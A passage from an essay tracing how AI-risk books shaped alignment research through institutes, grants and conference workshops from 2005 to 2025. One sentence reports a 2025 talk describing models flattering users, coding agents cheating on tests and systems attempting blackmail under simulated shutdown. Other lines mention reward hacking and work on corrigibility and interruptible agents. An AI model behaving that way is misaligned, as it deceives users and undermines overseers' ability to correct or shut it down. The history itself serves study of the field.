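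The view fits the agenda papers less well. MIRI had existed for 14 years when Soares and Fallenstein wrote theirs. Russell was already convinced by 2013, and Dewey was Bostrom's colleague. Two *Concrete Problems* authors had already written informally about AI safety, and there is no record of whether the book contributed to their interest. Hendrycks told Nonlinear that *The Limits of Morality*, by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, had motivated him to work exceptionally hard, and that he went into AI at a friend's suggestion. The books seem to have recruited people who took up the agendas more than people who wrote them.

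There is some evidence for the opposite view, that the books' philosophical style held the subject back until machine learning researchers restated it. Amodei and colleagues plainly thought the style was a problem, and Field cites Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical texts by their own colleagues. But any delay was short, since *Concrete Problems* came out less than two years after *Superintelligence*. Amodei and colleagues also suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received so little study because they show up mainly in capable agents acting in complicated environments, and such agents were only then becoming common. A researcher who wanted to study reward hacking in 2010 had few systems capable of it.

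An insider restating the argument was not enough on its own either. Russell and Norvig's 2009 textbook already contained the value-misalignment argument, but no comparable burst of research followed. The textbook gave students no problems to work on, so the comparison with *Concrete Problems* is imperfect, but it still counts against the idea that style was the main obstacle.

The two views also concern different people. Most of those who credit a book were students, or early enough in a doctorate to change subject, and were deciding what to do with their lives. A professor with a laboratory and unfinished papers is less free to change direction because of a book, and has more use for a problem that a student can start on right away. Seeing what the work would look like helped Perez and Nanda, who were already heading for technical careers. The philosophical style may well have put off some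 established researchers while it won over some of their students, and the surviving accounts come almost entirely from the students.

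## Research centres and grants connected to the authors

From 2005 onwards, a few research centres and funders provided many of the supervisors and salaries that students needed to work on alignment. Four of the five authors founded or worked at one of these organisations, most of which are older than the books by the authors connected with them.

| Body | Start | Connected authors | Their books |
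|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Bostrom, Ord | 2014, 2020 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Bostrom (board member) | 2014 |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | 2014 | Tegmark | 2017 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Bostrom, Russell (partners) | 2014, 2019 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 2016 | Russell | 2019 |
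| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | 2024 | Russell | 2019 |

### The institute behind two of the books

Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute with a small part of the technology writer James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the institute's history. At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. The fullest account of what followed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased.

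In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote papers on the same problems. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Work on the book thus seems to have helped turn the institute towards AI a few years before it was published. *The Precipice* also came out of the institute, where Ord and his colleagues had studied existential risk for over a decade.

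Up to 2016, Martin's school at Oxford, the insurer Amlin and private donors gave the institute a little over £4 million. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The staff grew to about 40, and members began to publish at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. One of these papers was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind.

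A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. Getting access to one small grant took 308 emails. The institute's largest team, on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. The faculty then decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

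### Cambridge, Boston and Berkeley

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* explains. None of the five authors founded it, but Bostrom's institute gave it practical help. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the institute, became the centre's first executive director.

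Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, with Tegmark as its president. Volunteers did nearly all its work in 2015, and it now has more than 35 full-time staff. It mostly funds research and campaigns. Tegmark's separate research group at MIT has worked on machine learning since around the time of *Life 3.0*. Much of that work is on what trained networks represent internally. In 2023, for example, Tegmark and his student Wes Gurnee showed that a simple linear calculation can extract the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' internal representations.

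The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) began in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, but did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. His seven named partners included Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, two professors at Cornell and two at Michigan. *Human Compatible* appeared in the fourth year of the first grant. A renewal of $11,955,246 over five years followed in January 2021 (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). With an extra $200,000 from Open Philanthropy for students and postdocs, the three grants total $17.7 million.

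Of the five research bodies, only the Leverhulme Centre clearly started after *Superintelligence* and with Bostrom's involvement. The Leverhulme Trust gave it £10 million, and Cambridge runs it with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). Its first deputy director was Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of machine learning. The announcement doesn't credit the book, and Oxford and Cambridge already had centres of their own before the book came out.

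The association was founded after all five books had come out. Russell chaired the committee that planned it in May 2024, following the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and it became a legal entity that November (CDAC Network). It holds an annual conference, and the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference list 58 items on subjects as varied as privacy in language models and which tasks people want robots to take over. In July 2026 Tegmark's institute published details of a $1.95 million grant to the association (Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026)). The grant links two of the authors' organisations, but it came five years or more after their books, and nothing in the record suggests that the books were the reason for it.

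### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants on 1 July 2015. It had received about 300 applications, which together asked for $105 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the sums it lists add up to $6.70 million. The institute's current page, Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The listed grants divide as follows:

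- 32 research projects received $4.76 million
- one centre, led by Bostrom and shared between Oxford and Cambridge, received $1.5 million
- four conferences and educational programmes received $0.45 million

Bostrom's centre received 22% of the money. Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727 (another 5%), for work on value alignment. Most of the rest went to people with no obvious tie to the authors, including Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a past president.

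Some projects were much closer to the books' argument than others. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI proposed toy models of a machine that has no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted machines to infer people's preferences from their choices, allowing for procrastination and bad planning. Daniel Weld at the University of Washington planned to stop machines from causing harmful side effects, a year before *Concrete Problems* made that a standard topic. Alex Aiken at Stanford proposed to prove that software for reasoning about probabilities follows the laws of probability, which would make an AI system more reliable but would not correct a wrong objective. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes summaries of all four projects.

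Open Philanthropy, which had added $1,186,000 to the fund, reviewed the results about a year and a half after the projects began. By then the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers. The reviewers thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more were promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. At least some of the six policy projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, and so might the eight run by people in effective altruism. The reviewers had also become more worried about proposals that mention AI safety but "in practice continue other work" that the researchers would have done anyway. They said they had not studied every project in depth.

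These grants gave established AI researchers a respectable reason to write about safety, and some of those researchers went on to do more work on it. But the grants don't show that 37 research groups switched to alignment research.

### Open Philanthropy's early academic grants

Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, received $255,160 in the 2015 round. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave him $1,337,600 over four years to support his research and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend a fifth of his research time on this work, which included defending models against deliberately misleading inputs, getting them to detect when they are likely to be wrong, and giving them goals in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems mattered most but preferred not to restrict his research.

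The same year, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years to researchers in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio's group received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University shared $800,000. Open Philanthropy chose Bengio largely because many of the most talented young machine learning researchers passed through his laboratory. Some of its advisers had reservations about his plans, but it said it would consider the grant worthwhile even if he followed them exactly (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

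Together with the funding for CHAI's launch, these grants total about $9.3 million, more than the whole 2015 round. The funder explained its reasons for each grant without mentioning any of the five books. It wanted to train students, make technical progress and establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. All three grants came before *Life 3.0* was published in August 2017, so only *Superintelligence* could have influenced them.

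### University groups and their links to the authors

The table covers groups that had taken up alignment or closely related safety work by 2020, or had formally joined a centre for it.

| Group | Work | Visible link to an author |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, Berkeley | Assistance games, learning preferences | Russell himself; co-authorship with him |
| Evans, Oxford | Learning preferences from fallible people | Worked at Bostrom's institute; grant from Tegmark's |
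| Selman and Halpern, Cornell | Partners in CHAI | Russell's centre; Selman also had a grant from Tegmark's institute |
| Wellman and Singh Baveja, Michigan | Partners in CHAI | Russell's centre; Wellman also had a grant from Tegmark's institute |
| Liang, Stanford | Robustness, uncertainty, goals in ordinary language | Grant from Tegmark's institute |
| Dietterich, Oregon State | Acting cautiously when something unforeseen happens | Grant from Tegmark's institute |
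| Bengio, Pineau and Precup, Montreal | Safety research of their own choosing | No supervision or co-authorship; same funder as Russell |

Every group in the table has at least an indirect funding link, but that is partly because such groups are easiest to find in grant lists. A professor who read *Superintelligence* and assigned one unfunded student to the problem would not appear in those lists. The table is therefore better evidence of what kinds of link existed than of how common they were.

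Montreal is the most interesting row because it lacks the usual links. Commenters on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 forum thread, give much of the credit to David Krueger, then one of Bengio's graduate students, who ran safety meetups in the laboratory. Their testimony is only informal, but if they are right, a student influenced his supervisor. Krueger's concern could have come from a book, a blog or his own thinking.

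### Where the Berkeley researchers went

Several Berkeley researchers went on to work on AI safety elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the papers on assistance games and the off switch, became a professor at MIT in 2021. Rohin Shah finished his doctorate at CHAI in 2020 and joined DeepMind, where he came to lead alignment work. Adam Gleave, another of Russell's doctoral students, co-founded the safety research organisation FAR AI in 2022. Dragan later led AI safety work at Google DeepMind. Daniel Brown, who taught the alignment course at Utah without using any of the five books, had been a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley.

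Any count of people working on Russell's ideas will therefore credit *Human Compatible* with some of what he achieved as a supervisor.

For some people, the influence of a book can't be separated from that of a research centre. Alex Turner and Scott Emmons both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and spent time at CHAI, Russell's centre, before joining Google DeepMind. Turner interned at CHAI and later returned as a postdoctoral researcher, and Emmons did his doctorate there with Russell. Bostrom's book gave them a reason to look for such work, and they might have done their doctorates on something else if they hadn't read it, but without the centre they might not have found a job in the field.

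Christian, by contrast, entered the field after writing about it. In 2025 he published *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* as first author, with colleagues at Oxford. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. The team gave ten openly available reward models questions about values and had them score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). Models trained for similar purposes often scored the same answers differently, and the models tended to overrate common words. The problem is close to the one in his book, where a system learns something other than what its designers intended. The study counts as uptake only in an unusual sense, because he had spent years interviewing the researchers whose field he joined, and writing the book is more likely to have led him there than anything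 a reader could have learned from it.

### Whether *Superintelligence* brought in the money

Of the five books, *Superintelligence*, which came out of a research institute, has the best claim to have also produced institutions. Sandberg writes that his institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) says that the institute's growth "follows" the book. Both statements describe the order of events, and a university press office has good reason to mention a bestseller. The institute's funding from Martin's school for work on future technology also ended in 2014, so the institute would have been looking for new donors whether or not the book sold.

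There is more evidence about two donors. Musk recommended the book on 3 August 2014, in a post that the International Business Times' *Elon Musk* reprints, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Five months later he gave the $10 million that paid for most of the 2015 grants. But he said he gave it because leading AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for safety research. "I agree with them", he said, in the announcement quoted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. By then Musk was also an adviser to the Cambridge centre (CSER (2015)), so he had other sources for the same ideas. Perhaps the book made him worried and the letter persuaded him that there was somebody worth funding.

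The second donor, Open Philanthropy, matters more for universities. In September 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, explained on its website why he had stopped being sceptical about AI risk. He had known the value-misalignment argument since 2007, but few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, and he guessed that they had strong reasons not to be. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers better, "saw how *Superintelligence* was received" and heard reports from a Future of Life Institute conference, among other things. He called his change of mind a major factor in the organisation's decision to work on AI.

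Karnofsky credits the book's reception rather than its argument. If AI researchers had a decisive reply to Bostrom, a bestseller should have prompted them to give it, and Karnofsky presumably noticed that none came. An obscure journal article could hardly have had this effect, however good its reasoning. *Superintelligence* may therefore have contributed to CHAI, Liang's grant and the Montreal grants even if no professor involved had read it. His account doesn't show how much it contributed, because he names several causes without ranking them.

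People from Bostrom's institute also helped decide where the money went. Dewey, whom the institute hired in 2012, helped run the 2015 grants and then took charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, including Liang's grant. Nick Beckstead, whose work appears on the institute's list of key papers, handled the renewal of CHAI's grant. Bostrom could have influenced these grants through the people he worked with, who could learn his views without reading his book.

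### Money and supervision without the books

The main objection to crediting the books is that money and supervision would produce the same pattern without them. Professors apply for the grants on offer, and doctoral students usually work on what their supervisors know, so both groups could take up AI risk without having read Bostrom or Russell.

This argument has considerable merit, and the reviewers' worry about relabelled projects supports it. But the grants were often too small to persuade researchers to change direction. Many of the 2015 projects received around $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected a single graduate student to cost. Bengio's institute was already fairly well funded, and he told Open Philanthropy that he could use only $400,000 more a year. A researcher in his position doesn't need to feign an interest in safety to pay his students. Millions also went unspent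 at Oxford, which shows that a grant achieves little when nobody can be hired with it.

The grants could explain why researchers took up AI risk without the books having persuaded them. But if *Superintelligence* helped to persuade Musk or Karnofsky to fund the work, the book would still have influenced researchers indirectly, through the grants.

Some evidence to test that claim probably already exists. About eight of the 37 projects in 2015 were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its money. Someone could compare what those eight applicants published over the next five years with the work of applicants who just missed out. If both groups kept working on safety at similar rates, the grants were not the reason they stayed. With so few cases, only a large difference would be convincing, but the institute could add the marginal cases from its later rounds.

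Reading each grantee's papers from the three years before and after the award could help show whether they had relabelled existing work. Dietterich or Liang may have changed research subject in 2015, or may have changed only how the first paragraph of each paper described the work.

Supervision is harder to test, because students pick supervisors who share their interests. Statements that doctoral applicants write before they have a supervisor would be the most useful documents. CHAI and similar groups could count how many applicants mentioned one of the books, a technical paper or a person, and publish anonymous totals. Applicants may flatter the professor they hope to work with, so mentions of *Human Compatible* at Berkeley would be weak evidence. Mentions of *Superintelligence* there, or of either book at a department with no connection to the authors, would be more informative.

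## Workshops and symposia at AI conferences, 2015–2020

Conference organisers choose which workshops to accept, so their programmes show when they thought AI risk belonged alongside ordinary research. The earliest workshop discussed here was held in January 2015, about six months after *Superintelligence* came out. By 2017, Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell had all appeared on the programme of a major AI conference. None of the five authors organised the technical workshops that began in 2016. The people who organised them wrote mostly about reliability, and later about alignment.

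### Ethics workshops at AAAI

The first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics met in Austin on 25 January 2015. The dblp index entry, *AAAI Workshop* (2015), lists 14 papers edited by Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher. Judging by the titles, five were about keeping advanced AI under control. Tegmark wrote one, and Armstrong, Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote another, "Corrigibility". Most of the rest came from machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions.

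In the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), a speaker from Liverpool reported that many of the day's speakers discussed the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between letting a train kill five people and diverting it to kill one. The Liverpool team had built a filter that rejects a robot's unethical options. For example, if every way of avoiding a person leaves that person to fall into a hole, the robot has to bump into them. The team then proved that the filter works as its programmer intended. The speaker mentioned the problem behind "Corrigibility" only in brackets, noting that a machine maximising a single score might avoid situations in which its trainer would correct it.

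Walsh chaired the second workshop, in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. About six of the 11 papers in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* dealt with the books' subjects, a larger share than at the first workshop. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized instrumental convergence. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed "quantilizers", machines that choose at random among their better options because the very best one may be an extreme plan nobody wanted.

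Walsh argued that a runaway increase in machine intelligence might never happen, because each generation of machines might improve by less than the one before (Conn 2016, *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*). If the first gain were 10 points and each later gain were half the previous one, the total gain would never pass 20. People in the audience objected loudly. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that the two sides didn't disagree, since Walsh was saying an intelligence explosion might not happen and the audience was saying it might.

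The afternoon was devoted to researchers with grants from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The institute's tentative programme, *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), lists Russell as giving a talk and joining the closing panel. Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, name the same six panellists as the programme. But Conn, writing four days after the event, names seven people and shows their photograph, and Russell is not among them. The official report seems to have copied the programme. A count of the authors' appearances based on programmes alone will therefore sometimes include people who did not appear.

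The programme of the third workshop, in San Francisco in February 2017, again included Russell, on a panel called "Value Alignment: what and how?" and as co-author of a talk on the off switch (AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*).

### Bostrom at NIPS

NIPS was a more important test because in 2015 it was the main meeting for the researchers behind deep learning. Its organisers had revived "symposia", long sessions on subjects that might otherwise dominate the conference. According to *Machine Learning Futures* (2016), they chose "Algorithms Among Us", on the effects of machine learning on society, as one of three symposia. Michael Osborne of Oxford, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organised the session.

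The organisers said they aimed to address privacy, military robots, employment and liability. They also wanted machine learning researchers to join the public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought had happened in genetics. This suggests that *Superintelligence* could indirectly influence even researchers who rejected it, because they might want to respond to the publicity it had helped to create.

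Bostrom spoke for 20 minutes after the dinner break and then joined a panel on research priorities, according to CSER's *NIPS 2015*. *NIPS Symposium 2015* (Conn, 2015) had billed him as the author of a bestseller. The other panellists included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

Legg made the clearest reference to *Superintelligence* at any of these events. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that Legg recommended research on keeping a system's goals stable, making systems interruptible, containing them, and formalising thought experiments such as those in the book. Armstrong and Orseau's paper on interruptible agents followed the next year, but Legg's advice may not have prompted it, since Armstrong had already worked on the paper "Corrigibility".

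Krakovna, who helped to organise the symposium, reports that almost 4,000 people attended the whole conference but gives no figure for the symposium itself. Even a headcount would not show why people came. LeCun and Ng were among the most famous people in the field, and some of the audience may have come to hear them rather than Bostrom.

### From "threat to humanity" to "robustness"

In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, helped organise two workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", at ICML in June and at NIPS in December. His call for the December workshop contrasts with the call for the AAAI workshop that February.

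| | AAAI, February 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is the future of AI, and what should we do about it now? | How can we build systems that cope with new or hostile inputs? |
| What could go wrong | AI could be a "threat to or saviour for humanity" | Self-driving cars or surgical assistants could fail |
| Human values | Mechanisms to ensure moral behaviour | Learning a value function, and acting when unsure of it |
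| Human control | Safeguards within AI research | Monitoring systems too large for people to watch closely |
| Effects on society | Work, weapons and commerce | None listed |

The December call, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), listed robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning and monitoring as topics. "Awareness" meant a system's ability to recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. A researcher could submit a paper on any of these topics without having a view on superintelligence.

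The vocabulary did not shift neatly from "superintelligence" to "robustness, interpretability and safe exploration". The word "superintelligence" is missing from the AAAI topic list but appears in two titles on the programme. The December call contains neither "interpretability" nor "safe exploration", although it covers monitoring, which overlaps with interpretability, and how to act in unfamiliar situations, which is related to safe exploration.

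Some of the contrast between the two calls would have existed even if nobody's views had changed, because AAAI's workshop was for anyone interested in ethics and Steinhardt's was for machine learning researchers. Comparing the AAAI workshops with each other is fairer, because Walsh chaired in both years. In 2017 the organisers dropped "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" from the topics and added "value alignment in autonomous systems". The language became more technical there too, but the topics still included the books' central problem.

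Steinhardt's two calls for papers differed in a similar way. For the June workshop, Steinhardt (2016) asked how an agent should act in radically new situations when it is unsure of its "loss function", the standard term for the quantity a model learns to minimise. In the September call for the December workshop, he asked about uncertainty over a "value function" and whether a system reflects its users' values, which is much closer to Russell's proposal. The organisers had also changed. The June team included Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and the December team included Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

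Steinhardt posted the first call in April 2016, two months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-authored. The paper can't have introduced this vocabulary to the workshops, although the same people were probably working on both.

### The return of alignment

Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and David Duvenaud, three of the five organisers of the December 2016 workshop, ran another, "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", at NIPS a year later with Anca Dragan and David Krueger. In their description, they compared misaligned machines to employees with bad incentives and mentioned learning agents that "hack" their reward. They asked for papers on learning what people want, on reliable engineering, and on people and machines that reason imperfectly.

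The organisers seem more likely to have found machine learning researchers readier to hear about alignment, or to have gained confidence from the first workshops, than to have changed their minds about the problem within a year. None of the five authors was on the programme, but their students and colleagues were, including Owain Evans from Bostrom's institute.

The table lists these events and the conference that followed them. "Authors" means only the people who wrote the five books, and a dash means the organisers' pages give no figure.

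| Event | Organisers | Authors on the programme | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI ethics workshop, January 2015 | Walsh (editor of the papers) | Tegmark (paper) | 14 papers |
| Algorithms Among Us, NIPS, December 2015 | Osborne, Shanahan, Weller | Bostrom (talk and panel) | – |
| AAAI ethics workshop, February 2016 | Walsh and others | Tegmark; Russell listed | 7 talks, 6 posters, about 12 short talks |
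| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML, June 2016 | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | – | – |
| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS, December 2016 | Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Liang | – | 29 papers |
| AAAI ethics workshop, February 2017 | Walsh and five others | Russell (talk and panel) | 11 talks |
| Aligned AI, NIPS, December 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Krueger, Dragan | None | 10 talks, and posters |
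| AI, Ethics, and Society, February 2018 | AAAI and ACM | Russell (programme committee) | 32 papers given as talks |

### Absorbed or relabelled

Machine learning researchers may have absorbed the books' concern and turned it into problems they could work on. The sponsors of the 2016 NIPS workshop, including Open Philanthropy and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), hoped for this. In *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, CSER says that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It counts all 29 papers as AI safety.

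By contrast, the organisers say in their own summary, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, that they want to strengthen "reliability engineering", and they leave out value learning, one of the five subjects in Steinhardt's call. A researcher who read only this summary would have had little reason to connect the workshop with Bostrom.

That supports the other reading, in which people who already studied reliability gained a new label and a new sponsor. Engineers and security researchers had long worried about how software handles unexpected or hostile inputs. The invited speakers at the 2016 workshop included Doug Tygar, a computer security researcher, and Zinkevich, who presented "Rules for Reliable Machine Learning" (2016). This kind of research also continued without any mention of alignment. The subjects listed for a 2019 ICML workshop on robust deep learning included detecting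 anomalies, measuring uncertainty and security, which would all make sense without the books.

The titles of the ten talks at the 2017 workshop suggest that both readings are partly right. Three talks were on robustness: Ian Goodfellow's on hostile inputs, one on models used on data that differs from their training data, and one on safer classification. The other seven are hard to explain as older reliability work under a new name, because they dealt with what a system should aim for and how people can supervise or stop it. Satinder Singh, for example, talked about a machine that asks people which side effects they mind, and Hadrien Hendrikx extended safe interruption to several learning agents at once.

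The workshops covered the books' arguments about value misalignment and the off-switch problem but mostly left out sudden takeoff and extinction, at least in the calls for papers from the machine learning conferences. Similarly, in the AI Impacts surveys, agreement with Russell's argument grew much faster than belief in a rapid takeoff. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan were Russell's colleagues, so the workshops may have drawn more on his research than on anyone's book.

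### Two meetings by invitation

Tegmark's institute also ran two meetings of its own, where the organisers chose both the speakers and the audience. The first was in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Russell and Tegmark were on the organising committee with nine others, including Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organisers kept journalists out and agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

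The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in the group photograph. Ord is one of them, so four of the five authors were there. Osborne, Shanahan and Weller, who ran the NIPS symposium eleven months later, also attended. The meeting may have given them the idea for the symposium, or they may have been invited because they already cared about the subject. Either way, these personal contacts, rather than the book, could explain Bostrom's place at NIPS.

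The second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, had about 150 participants, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark spoke, and Ord is again in the photograph. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, also names all six organisers of the June 2016 workshop at ICML, so the same fairly small group of people kept meeting.

In these private meetings, the 2015 session on an intelligence explosion became "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" in 2017, just as organisers of open workshops were turning to robustness and value alignment. People apparently spoke of superintelligence in private but used terms like reliability in open calls for papers.

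Participants at Asilomar also agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers had surveyed the participants beforehand, rewritten the principles in small groups and then polled everyone on competing versions, so the final list was bound to consist of statements that few people there opposed. Support could also be grudging. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington agreed that researchers should not assume an upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but he was bothered that the principle seemed to imply an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

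### A conference of its own

In February 2018 AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, held the first annual conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES) in New Orleans. It continued much of the work of Walsh's workshops. Four of the six organisers of the 2017 workshop joined its programme committee, as did Russell. The conference's six sponsors included Tegmark's institute, IBM and DeepMind's ethics group.

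The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (2018) opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", but none of the five authors was on it. Value alignment had one of the eight sessions, with four of the 32 papers. One of the four, by Ryan Carey, was about how an assistance game can fail to keep a machine correctable. The other sessions covered subjects such as bias, transparency, legal responsibility and the moral status of machines. The philosopher Patrick Lin gave an invited talk, "Beyond Value Alignment", in which he used self-driving cars to show that good values can conflict even over where to drive within a lane.

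AIES gave the books' subject a small but permanent place at a mainstream conference. In 2019 and 2020, researchers who wanted a narrower focus could also go to SafeAI at AAAI, AISafety at IJCAI (another general AI conference) or SafeML at ICLR (a deep learning conference). The use of "safe" in all three names shows that the word had become an acceptable label, though it covers ordinary reliability as well as the control of superintelligent machines.

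### The scale by 2025

Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, held an alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025, just before NeurIPS. Gleave (2025) reports in *AI in 2025* that it had over 300 attendees, making it FAR AI's largest workshop so far. That is twice as many people as attended Asilomar and about four times as many as appear in the Puerto Rico photograph.

Paper counts measure the field's growth better than attendance, which understates it because organisers decide how many people to admit. The 2016 NIPS workshop had 29 papers, while Roytburg and Miller's count of safety papers averages nearly 500 a year from 2020 to 2025. Their count uses broader keywords and covers more venues than one workshop, but researchers clearly no longer needed a special workshop to publish on safety.

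Gleave's opening talk also differed from anything on the 2015 programmes. He described models that flatter their users, coding agents that cheat on tests, and systems that attempt blackmail when facing a simulated shutdown. Ten years after Legg had to recommend formalising thought experiments about such behaviour, Gleave could show experiments. He dates the "explosion of interest" in alignment to FAR AI's first workshop, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and doesn't mention any of the five books.

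## Senior researchers who changed their minds, and those who did not

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both played down the danger of superintelligent AI in 2018, but by mid-2023 they were warning the public about it. Yann LeCun, who led the development of deep learning with them, still disagrees. Bengio had read *Human Compatible* before it came out. He says the book made him more aware of the risk, but that it took ChatGPT to make him change course.

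### What they said before ChatGPT

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or thought them a distraction. Khatchadourian also thought that *Superintelligence* had helped to polarise the debate and so made it difficult for researchers to take a middle position in public.

Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) contains interviews with 23 well-known people in AI, including Bostrom and Russell. Ford, who writes about automation, spoke to them between February and August 2018 and brought up the risk of losing control of AI with nearly all of them. They could revise the text before publication, so it should reflect their considered views.

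When Ford asked about Musk's and Hawking's warnings of an AI that keeps improving itself, Bengio said he was not worried. He called such scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" and incompatible with how researchers built AI. He was happy for some people to study such scenarios, but thought they might distract from killer robots and political advertising. Open Philanthropy had begun funding safety research in his group the year before, so he evidently took the money without sharing the funder's worries.

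Hinton told Ford that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats than AI. He expected neural networks to take a long time to reason as well as people. He also thought there was a very small chance that AI would hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person by the end of the next decade.

Neither man was asked about a book, so their replies aren't verdicts on *Superintelligence*. LeCun's reply is at least partly a verdict on it, because Ford asked him about Bostrom's argument by name. LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build general AI would begin by telling it to make as many paper clips as possible. When Ford pointed out that the example was meant to be cartoonish, LeCun answered more generally that designers don't have to write down a machine's values in advance, because they can train it to behave well, as parents do with children. He also compared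 worrying about control to worrying about brakes before anyone had invented the engine.

LeCun also rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff. He expected AI to help design better AI, but thought that people who predicted a takeoff ignored the friction in any such process, which must eventually run short of resources.

David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's Watson, also discussed the paper clip story, asking why anyone would give a machine that makes paper clips power over the electrical grid. This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that designers will know which powers are dangerous.

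### The 2019 debate on instrumental convergence

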